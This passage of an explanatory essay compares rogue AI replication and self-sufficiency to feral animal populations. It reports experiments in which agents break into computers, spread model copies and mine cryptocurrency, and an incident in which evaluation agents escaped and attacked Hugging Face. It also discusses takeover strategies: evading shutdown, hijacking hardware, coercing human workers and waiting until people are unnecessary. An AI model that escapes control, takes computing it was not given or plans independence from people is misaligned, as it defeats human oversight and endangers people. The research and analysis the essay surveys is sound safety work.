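The analogy with animals is weakest for repairs. Some of the work is in software. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, lists setting up a language model to keep running through hardware failures among tasks that take an expert programmer more than 20 hours. But software can't replace a dead power supply. Copies of a rogue AI could move to another machine when one broke, so they wouldn't need anyone to repair that particular machine. They would still need people to maintain computers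 in general, unless AI could make chips and machines without human labour.

The weights of a rogue model might also remain on a disk somewhere after its last running copy stopped, and if its developer had published them, they would be on thousands of disks. By contrast, the house mouse population on St Kilda was gone for good when its last member died. The closest living comparison to the model is probably a weed whose seeds lie in the soil for years after a farmer has pulled up every plant.

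### Bought and stolen computing time

A copy could pay for computing time or steal it. If it earned money honestly and rented a server, both the copy and the hosting company would benefit, which is closer to mutualism than to a pigeon's use of a ledge. If it got the money by fraud, the hosting company would still benefit, but at the victims' expense.

Stealing computing time is parasitic because the owner pays for the electricity and loses the use of the machine. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a small example from a December 2025 study by scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. They said that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining turns computing time into money, but there is no sign that the agent spent the money on keeping itself running.

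As with the pig in the maize field, how much harm a copy does is separate from how much it depends on people. A copy that always paid its rent would depend on human-built computers just as much as one that ran on hijacked machines. But people would respond to the two differently. Hosting companies can refuse a customer or raise prices, while the owners of hijacked machines first have to notice that something is wrong.

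In RepliBench's first published results, models were good at navigating the websites of companies that rent out computers and at handling cryptocurrency. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the test of passing identity checks like those at banks and other financial firms. AISI concluded that models would have trouble using ordinary finance without human helpers, though it expected later models to do much better on that test.

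### METR's analysis of rogue replication

METR uses the term "rogue replication" for AI systems that can acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and can evade shutdown. "Independently" here means without human direction, so a population on rented servers would qualify, although, unlike the island goats, it would still depend on people to maintain the computers it runs on.

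In 2024 METR analysed the danger of rogue AI as a chain of steps. Somebody steals or publishes a model's weights, or its developer loses control of it. Copies then earn money, legally or otherwise, and spend it on hardware to run more copies. Governments and companies fail to shut the population down, and it grows large enough to do serious harm. METR found no decisive barrier to this.

That is a weaker claim than saying rogue replication is likely. Escaping, earning money, obtaining hardware and surviving could each be hard but possible. For illustration, if each had an even chance of success, all four would succeed one time in 16. The analysis was also an argument rather than an experiment, and AISI found in its 2025 tests that no model could yet do everything replication requires.

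METR assessed the risk of rogue replication again in November 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. It estimated that the model could complete half of software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 40 minutes. Extrapolating past growth, METR put the upper limit on this task length for April 2026 at 13 hours 25 minutes, and it judged that models on that trend were very unlikely to be capable of rogue replication.

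Part of the reason was that agents do worse in messy surroundings than in tests. Some agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. A rogue system would face even messier surroundings, with fraud investigators and police looking for it.

METR cautioned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could have made progress faster than the trend. Its assessment also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, whose communications and legal teams had to approve the text. It covered the six months ending in spring 2026, so it gives no assurance about newer models.

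### Tests of self-replication

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains the longest record of progress. On 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at simplified versions of the early steps (obtaining money and computing power) and worst at installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

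AISI judged in that report that models were unlikely to succeed at self-replication in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in a row without anyone noticing. It had also seen no model spontaneously attempt to replicate. The tests therefore give some evidence about models' ability to replicate, but very little about how often they would try.

In the first RepliBench results, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations. A model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts meets that threshold, since its chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. Failing nine times before succeeding has no consequences in a test, but outside a test any of those failures might alert the owner of the computer.

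Newer tests combine the steps of self-replication. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a 2026 experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which agents broke into test computers, installed a model and started it, and the new copies then spread to other computers. In one run, Qwen 3.6 spread to computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The highest success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Live Science reports that those figures are for Anthropic's models, and that the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33%.

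In the 81% result, Anthropic's models installed Qwen rather than themselves. The researchers set the test up this way because Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, run on company servers and have no access to their own weights. The Qwen agents did copy their own weights. The experiment shows strong models spreading a different model whose weights are public. This is a real danger, but the experiment did not test whether a model could get closely guarded weights out of a company.

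Palisade also built a simulator in which copies keep spreading at the measured speed. In it, one agent became 13,000 in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of target computers, so its growth rate is like that of the first goats on an island with plenty to eat. The Decoder reports that the researchers call the result an upper limit. Their test computers had weak defences, and they had told the agents which machines to attack. A rogue agent would have to find vulnerable computers with powerful enough chips by itself.

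Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved in the study, makes a similar criticism in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thinks that even moderate monitoring in a real company would make the results much less frightening, and that sending 100 gigabytes across a network for every new copy would be very easy to notice. He also points out that malicious software has copied itself for decades. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, also considers the threat less novel than it seems, though Anthropic warns that it will arrive soon.

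Smaller models would be easier to hide and could run on cheaper devices, but slowly. The investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die* describes a study in which Anthropic ran a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) on 15 linked Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day, the length of a short book.

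In a separate test, a larger model called GLM-5.2 installed a small model on all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, and on seven in the other. Anthropic had made the devices easy to break into. GLM-5.2 installed a different model rather than a copy of itself, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did in Palisade's tests. According to Banyan Hill, Anthropic expected that small models could spread by themselves by the end of 2026.

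A year ago, AISI judged real-world success unlikely. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have since taken control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. This skill is related to replication but is not the same, and the test network had no security staff to respond. Speed also matters because the faster model's typical run used 73.1 million tokens. Most of those were probably text that the model reread rather than wrote, but producing even a hundredth of the total on the television boxes would take about three weeks.

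### Would scattered copies last?

People disagree about how hard it would be to end rogue replication. Some argue that scattered copies would be very difficult to remove completely, because suitable chips are spread across many countries and many kinds of owner, and no authority could inspect them all. Police have seldom eliminated a criminal network completely, even with great effort. In Palisade's test, the agent crossed borders as easily as it moved between machines in one region, whereas investigators would need the cooperation of every country involved.

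Goat eradication gives this argument some support. Managers twice declared Pinta free of goats when it wasn't, and killing the last 1,000 on Santiago took a year and a half. Copies could be harder to eradicate than goats, since a single one could restart the population. They could also adapt faster than dogs, which relied on natural selection over generations. In another part of Anthropic's study, each new copy of a small model received notes on what earlier copies had tried when installing software on unfamiliar hardware, which it could use immediately.

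Others expect rogue systems to be unable to afford hosting. Large models are expensive to run, and a rogue one would have to compete for chips with companies that have paying customers. It would also compete for income with newer models that do the same work better. A language model from 2020 would have been very valuable in 2011, but hardly anyone would pay for its work now. Published models lag behind the best private ones by four to eight months, according to external data that AISI cites, and a rogue population that could not train a successor would fall further behind every month.

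A version of the animals' growth rate shows how much the pricing argument depends on small margins. Suppose that each copy earns *e* dollars a month, that hosting costs *c* dollars a month per copy, and that people shut down a share *x* of the copies each month. If the copies spend everything on hosting, the population changes each month by the factor

λ = (1 − x) × e/c

With invented monthly figures of $2,200 earned, $2,000 for hosting and 5% shut down, the population's growth factor λ is 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, and the population grows by about 70% in a year. If a better model comes out and earnings fall by a tenth, λ drops to 0.94 and the population halves in a year. A rise in the price of hosting would have much the same effect. A rogue system that earned its money honestly would be a business with thin margins and ageing equipment, and most such businesses fail.

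The argument is much weaker for copies on hijacked computers, which pay nothing for hosting and so are not directly hurt by a rise in prices. Their growth depends on how many suitable computers they can break into and how soon the owners notice. Owners of the best chips have the most reason to watch them, because the chips were expensive and the owners want to use them. Household devices get much less attention but run models very slowly. A rogue AI that relied on hijacking would probably end up with many slow machines or a few good ones that it soon lost, although nobody has measured this.

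Both arguments also leave out new releases. Suppose that λ is 0.94 and that people release another 100 copies each month, deliberately or carelessly. By the formula for feral dogs, the population levels off at 100/(1 − 0.94), or about 1,700, even though the copies replicate too slowly to replace those lost. Shutting them down one by one would then achieve little, just as killing pigeons achieves little where people still feed them. Stopping the releases would be more useful, but that is hard once a model's weights are public.

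The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether people could remove every last copy, and the other is how many copies there could be. A small remnant of outdated models on neglected machines is compatible with both views, and seems more plausible than either complete removal or a large population that outbids ordinary companies. These models might go from a nuisance to a danger if they could improve themselves, but that would take far more computing power than a remnant could get.

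### The Hugging Face incident

The closest thing to a real case came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the agents had escaped from one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, which OpenAI later confirmed.

The agents were part of an OpenAI evaluation, so OpenAI was presumably paying for the computers that ran the models, whether it owned or rented them. Although the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, on this reading they still depended on computers that OpenAI could stop providing. They were much more like an owned animal that has got through a fence but still eats at home than like a feral population.

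Breaking into a platform doesn't show that the agents wanted to keep running after the test, so the incident gives little idea of what agents would do if they were trying to persist.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI confirmed that its agents had carried it out. At the speed in Palisade's simulator, even a day's delay in tracing rogue agents would give them ample time to spread, but only if there were enough badly defended computers with suitable chips.

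Sourbut, who uses the incident as his main example, still treated full escape as hypothetical in October, so there is no sign that a copy kept running elsewhere. A copy that ran quietly and attacked nobody might not have been noticed, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence than a search that found nothing. But the agents used OpenAI's own models. To run one elsewhere, they would first have had to get its weights out of the company, and nobody has reported that they did.

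## Whether AI systems could keep going without people

If everyone disappeared tomorrow, rogue AI copies on rented or hijacked computers would stop running when the electricity went out. Power stations need fuel, operators and repairs, so most would probably shut down within days or weeks. AI systems could last longer only if machines did the work that people now do in power stations, mines and factories. Ordinary companies might build such machines for profit, so AI that can keep running without people would not have to start out as rogue AI.

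### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, imagines that every human suddenly drops dead. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could still go on making copies of itself indefinitely, using the machines that support it. Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks that AI systems running on hardware like today's would need at least:

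- power plants and a grid to supply the chips
- mines for very pure quartz, the raw material for silicon
- factories that turn silicon into wafers and print circuits on them with lithography machines
- buildings to hold the chips
- robots that can run, repair and replace all of this, including other robots

Copies of an AI system could multiply for a while without new hardware, because more of them could run on the same chips if the models became smaller or more efficient. After that, they would need more chips and power. Over centuries, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with their own pollution and survive hazards such as geomagnetic storms.

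Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires more than independence does in animals. The goats on an uninhabited island only have to maintain their numbers, whereas Cotra's AI population has to grow until it reaches physical limits. AI systems that kept the same ten data centres running for centuries would be independent in the way the goats are, but not self-sufficient by her definition.

The definition also depends on what people have actually built. If AI could operate every power plant but people still did the work, the AI systems might not take over fast enough to survive the people's deaths. Cotra thinks AI companies and chip makers will automate their work as soon as they can, with a delay of at most a couple of years. In January 2026 she wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

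### Ten years or fifty

Cotra defended this forecast against the journalist Timothy B. Lee in their *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Lee gives less than a 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about robots. Cotra says manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which are not very useful mainly because their software is poor, so better AI would make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can grip an object just hard enough to lift it without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, who led the discussion, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers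 lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, and therefore the data to train a robot's touch. Other sensors might make up for this, as laser ranging helps self-driving cars whose cameras are worse than human eyes.

Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. That makes durability the more serious problem. He describes a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

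A calculation with invented production figures shows how much durability matters. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, they will make about 10 million in the tenth year from now, and about 20 million in total. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so ten years of doubling could be enough. But if each robot wore out after a week and nobody repaired it, only about 200,000 would be working at any time in the tenth year.

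Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. If output started at 10,000 a year and doubled every year, it would reach 100 million a year after about 13 years and a billion after about 17. So Lee and Cotra roughly agree on how fast production could grow, but disagree about whether today's humanoid robots are good enough to count as the start of that growth.

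Lee's doubts come partly from products that spread more slowly than he expected. He saw sidewalk delivery robots working well six years earlier and thought they would soon be everywhere, but they aren't. Ten years ago Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99% of cases correctly, and it proved very hard to predict when they would reach 99.99%. He also expects companies to keep pairing simple robots with people, such as a fixed robot arm that does most of a job cheaply while someone brings it parts and repairs it.

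The delivery robots are a weak guide to chip factories, because Lee himself thinks thin profits may have held the robots back, while chip makers can't meet demand. The robots may be a better guide to mines, logging and the thousands of small suppliers that chip factories rely on. Collier asked who would have a reason to automate those, and Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots. Language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time from very broad training, and she expects physical skills to develop the same way. If she's wrong, a few unprofitable jobs could keep AI dependent on people long after robots had taken over the rest.

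### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a fault on a particular machine.

Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge before then, because automating those workers would be profitable, and that AI might also become good enough at learning to start an unfamiliar job badly and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that the profits would be so large, since he thinks most routine work in these factories is already automated and people remain to handle unexpected faults. But staff shortages hurt most when unexpected faults occur, so companies have a strong incentive to automate that work too. Neither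 has evidence on how quickly AI could learn to do it.

AI systems might also be able to keep going without robots or conventional factories. Cotra can imagine very capable AI directing people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Unlike chips, such machines could repair and replace themselves as animals do. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it might take decades. He points out that aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet engineers are nowhere near building a bird. This disagreement accounts for some of the gap between their forecasts, because Cotra expects much faster discoveries from systems more intelligent than any human.

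### A small human workforce

AI systems could depend on far fewer people long before they could keep going without any. Cotra describes a weaker milestone, in which an AI population relies on a small group of unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces. The AI systems have the expertise and tell the workers where to go and what to do. Lee agrees that such an arrangement could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, if people were willing to do it.

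Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers would be needed. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the remaining work is scattered. A mine in Chile needs someone on site, and other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Even if robots did 99% of each job, one person couldn't do the last 1% in both Chile and Taiwan on the same afternoon.

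Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. If the number is 50 million, automating 99% of the work would leave 500,000 people, assuming the remaining work could be divided evenly among them. Reducing that to 5,000 would require automating 99.99%, and going from 99% to 99.99% took Waymo a long time. More people would be needed if the remaining work were scattered across different jobs, so Cotra's figure of a few thousand seems plausible only close to full self-sufficiency.

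The number of people an AI needs matters because a small workforce is easier to control. Cotra worries that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it could coerce them or find enough willing helpers. An AI that needed 50 million would need the cooperation of much of an economy. In either case it would still depend on people, as a village dog does, but unlike the dog it could direct their work.

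### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

A post by AI Impacts, a research group, uses this dependence to argue against one picture of human extinction. In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everybody on Earth suddenly falling over dead. AI Impacts replies that in a society like today's, the AI would probably destroy itself too. The argument runs roughly as follows:

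1. An AI that wants to kill everyone has long-term goals, and it has to survive to pursue them.
2. It needs electricity from a grid that people run, with parts that people make and replace.
3. Its chips last about 5 to 7 years.
4. Making new chips takes a supply chain spread across the world, with only a few key companies at each step and much of the knowledge in engineers' heads.
5. The AI could be confident of replacing all this only after testing that it could.
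6. If it kills everyone before that, it gambles its own future.

The argument gives an AI a motive to keep people alive for a while, but it doesn't show that the AI couldn't kill them. The weakest step is probably the first. AI Impacts admits that an AI without long-term goals would not care about its survival, though such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. The post also notes that some humans kill others and then themselves. An AI could do the same, or misjudge how well it would manage alone.

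The argument also doesn't establish how long people would remain necessary. That depends on how quickly the existing equipment would fail and whether AI systems could replace it in time.

### How long chips last

Most AI models run on chips called GPUs, and estimates of how long these last range from one year to more than eight. Tom's Hardware reported an unnamed Google architect's claim that they last one to three years. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced the claim to an anonymous investor's post, apparently a screenshot from a paid interview.

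Tom's Hardware also extrapolated a yearly failure rate of about 9% from a training run at Meta, in which 16,384 GPUs caused 220 interruptions in 54 days. But Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that Meta counted interruptions, not replaced chips, and a restart fixes most memory errors. Staff at Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois with 1,056 GPUs, replaced only six. That is 0.36% a year for the A100 model and 0.82% for the newer H100, though the H100 records covered less than five months.

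In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues found that the reliability of the 18,688 GPUs in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years, depended on how well heat escaped. Goedecke reads their results as showing that, in the coolest cages, over 90% of the GPUs in the best positions and over 60% of those in the worst still worked after six years. If chips kept failing at the same average rates, between 43% and 84% would still work after ten years, though old chips may fail faster.

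Companies often stop using chips long before they break. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that newer chips do far more work for the same electricity, so an old one can cost more to run than it earns. An analyst cited in Fortune (2026) estimates that AI hardware has an economic life of about three years. These financial pressures would not matter to an AI alone on Earth, which would have no rent to pay and no competitors with newer chips.

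AI Impacts' figure of 5 to 7 years is a reasonable estimate of how long a company might keep a GPU, but probably too low for how long the chip can work. A large stock of chips could last an AI well over a decade if it kept them cool and powered.

That condition is important because all these records come from machines that people were looking after. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that each group of GPUs on Delta was out of service for an average of 9 to 10 minutes a day. One memory error took 19 hours to clear. Engineers reset or rebooted the machines and replaced faulty parts. Software might do many of the resets, but somebody still has to replace a failed pump. The figures describe survival while human support continues, as does a count of pups at a well-stocked dump.

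### Stockpiles and simpler factories

Some critics of the self-doom argument think an AI could begin with very little, such as a single chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. In their scenario, the AI is highly intelligent and scavenges more chips and panels from houses and data centres, while the robots build more robots out of scrap. Solar panels can work for around 30 years, so it doesn't need the grid. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts post objects more generally that it overlooks partial solutions that anyone trying to solve the AI's problems would notice.

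The scenario depends heavily on how much computing power such an AI needs. If one chip could run an AI as capable as a leading scientist, the world's existing chips could run an enormous number of them. If it took a large data centre, solar panels salvaged from roofs would supply little of the power needed, and the AI would have to keep the data centre's cooling and networks working from the first day. Household devices today run only small models, and slowly.

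Stockpiles run down, so the AI would eventually have to make chips. The same critics reply that it wouldn't need to copy today's industry, which companies have organised to make chips cheaply rather than simply. The most advanced factories print whole patterns at once with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that are very hard to build. An electron beam can draw equally fine patterns with much simpler equipment, but it draws them bit by bit, which is far too slow to compete. An AI without competitors could build huge numbers of these slow machines instead.

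This removes one of the hardest steps, but the AI would still need pure silicon, chemicals, vacuum pumps and a way to test the results. It would also have to learn how to make them work together while its older chips were failing. The longer its chips last, the more mistakes it can make and still succeed. An AI that already had millions of capable robots would have a fair chance, but one with two robots and a solar panel would probably need to be lucky as well as intelligent.

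### Waiting until people are unnecessary

An AI that understood the risk could avoid it by waiting. RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on AI and extinction in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They concluded that an AI could wipe people out only if it aimed to, controlled the key physical systems, could persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and could keep going without human support. It would need to keep going because killing the survivors would take further action after society had started to collapse.

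RAND's requirement is much easier to meet than Cotra's. An AI might have to operate alone for only a few years to finish killing people, and existing chips could last that long if it could power and maintain them. It would meet RAND's requirement even if it broke down for good a decade later. The prospect of breaking down would therefore deter only an AI that cares what happens after it has killed everyone.

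If it does care, it has little reason to hurry. Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on these dangers, argues in a reply to RAND that an AI that had taken control could keep it indefinitely. The AI could order people to build what it needed, and it could kill them later or not at all.

AI Impacts objects that people would notice an AI learning to run power grids and make chips, even if they couldn't tell whether it was lying about its intentions. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that people could bomb an AI's data centres or cut the power until it had finished building its own robot economy. The essay suggests that the AI might first rule one country through human figureheads and build the robots there, but an economy large enough to replace the world's would be hard to hide.

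Secrecy may be unnecessary, though. If Cotra is right, companies will build the robots and automate the factories openly because it is profitable. RAND warns in a separate paper that a software update could make millions of robots in ordinary use serve a hostile AI. People would then see robots running power plants, but could not tell from that whether the AI planned to do without humans.

### Planning to leave

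No feral animal has planned to live without people. People took goats to islands and moved pigs around Tennessee for their own reasons. The house mice on St Kilda did nothing to prepare for people leaving. Even dingoes adapted to the bush only through natural selection.

An AI could deliberately prepare for independence by storing spare parts, practising running a mine or a power station, and delaying any break with people until its tests had gone well. Because it could prepare, the animal record is a poor guide to how long the transition would take. The AI would also be less likely to end up like an abandoned dog, which finds out whether it can feed itself only after people stop feeding it.

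An AI could also get help from people. Cotra expects that an AI might reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needs, perhaps in secret, as in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. It could also pay people, many of whom would not know what they were helping to build. AI Impacts thinks it would be hard to win over everyone with the relevant skills, since they live all over the world under different governments. This would get easier as robots replaced more of these people.

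People can plan as well. Cotra would like somebody to work out each year how many humans could die without affecting the AI systems. Nobody can find this out for feral animals until the people have left. The owners of a chip factory could get part of the answer for AI by sending the staff home for a month and seeing what broke, though an AI in charge of the factory would learn the same thing.
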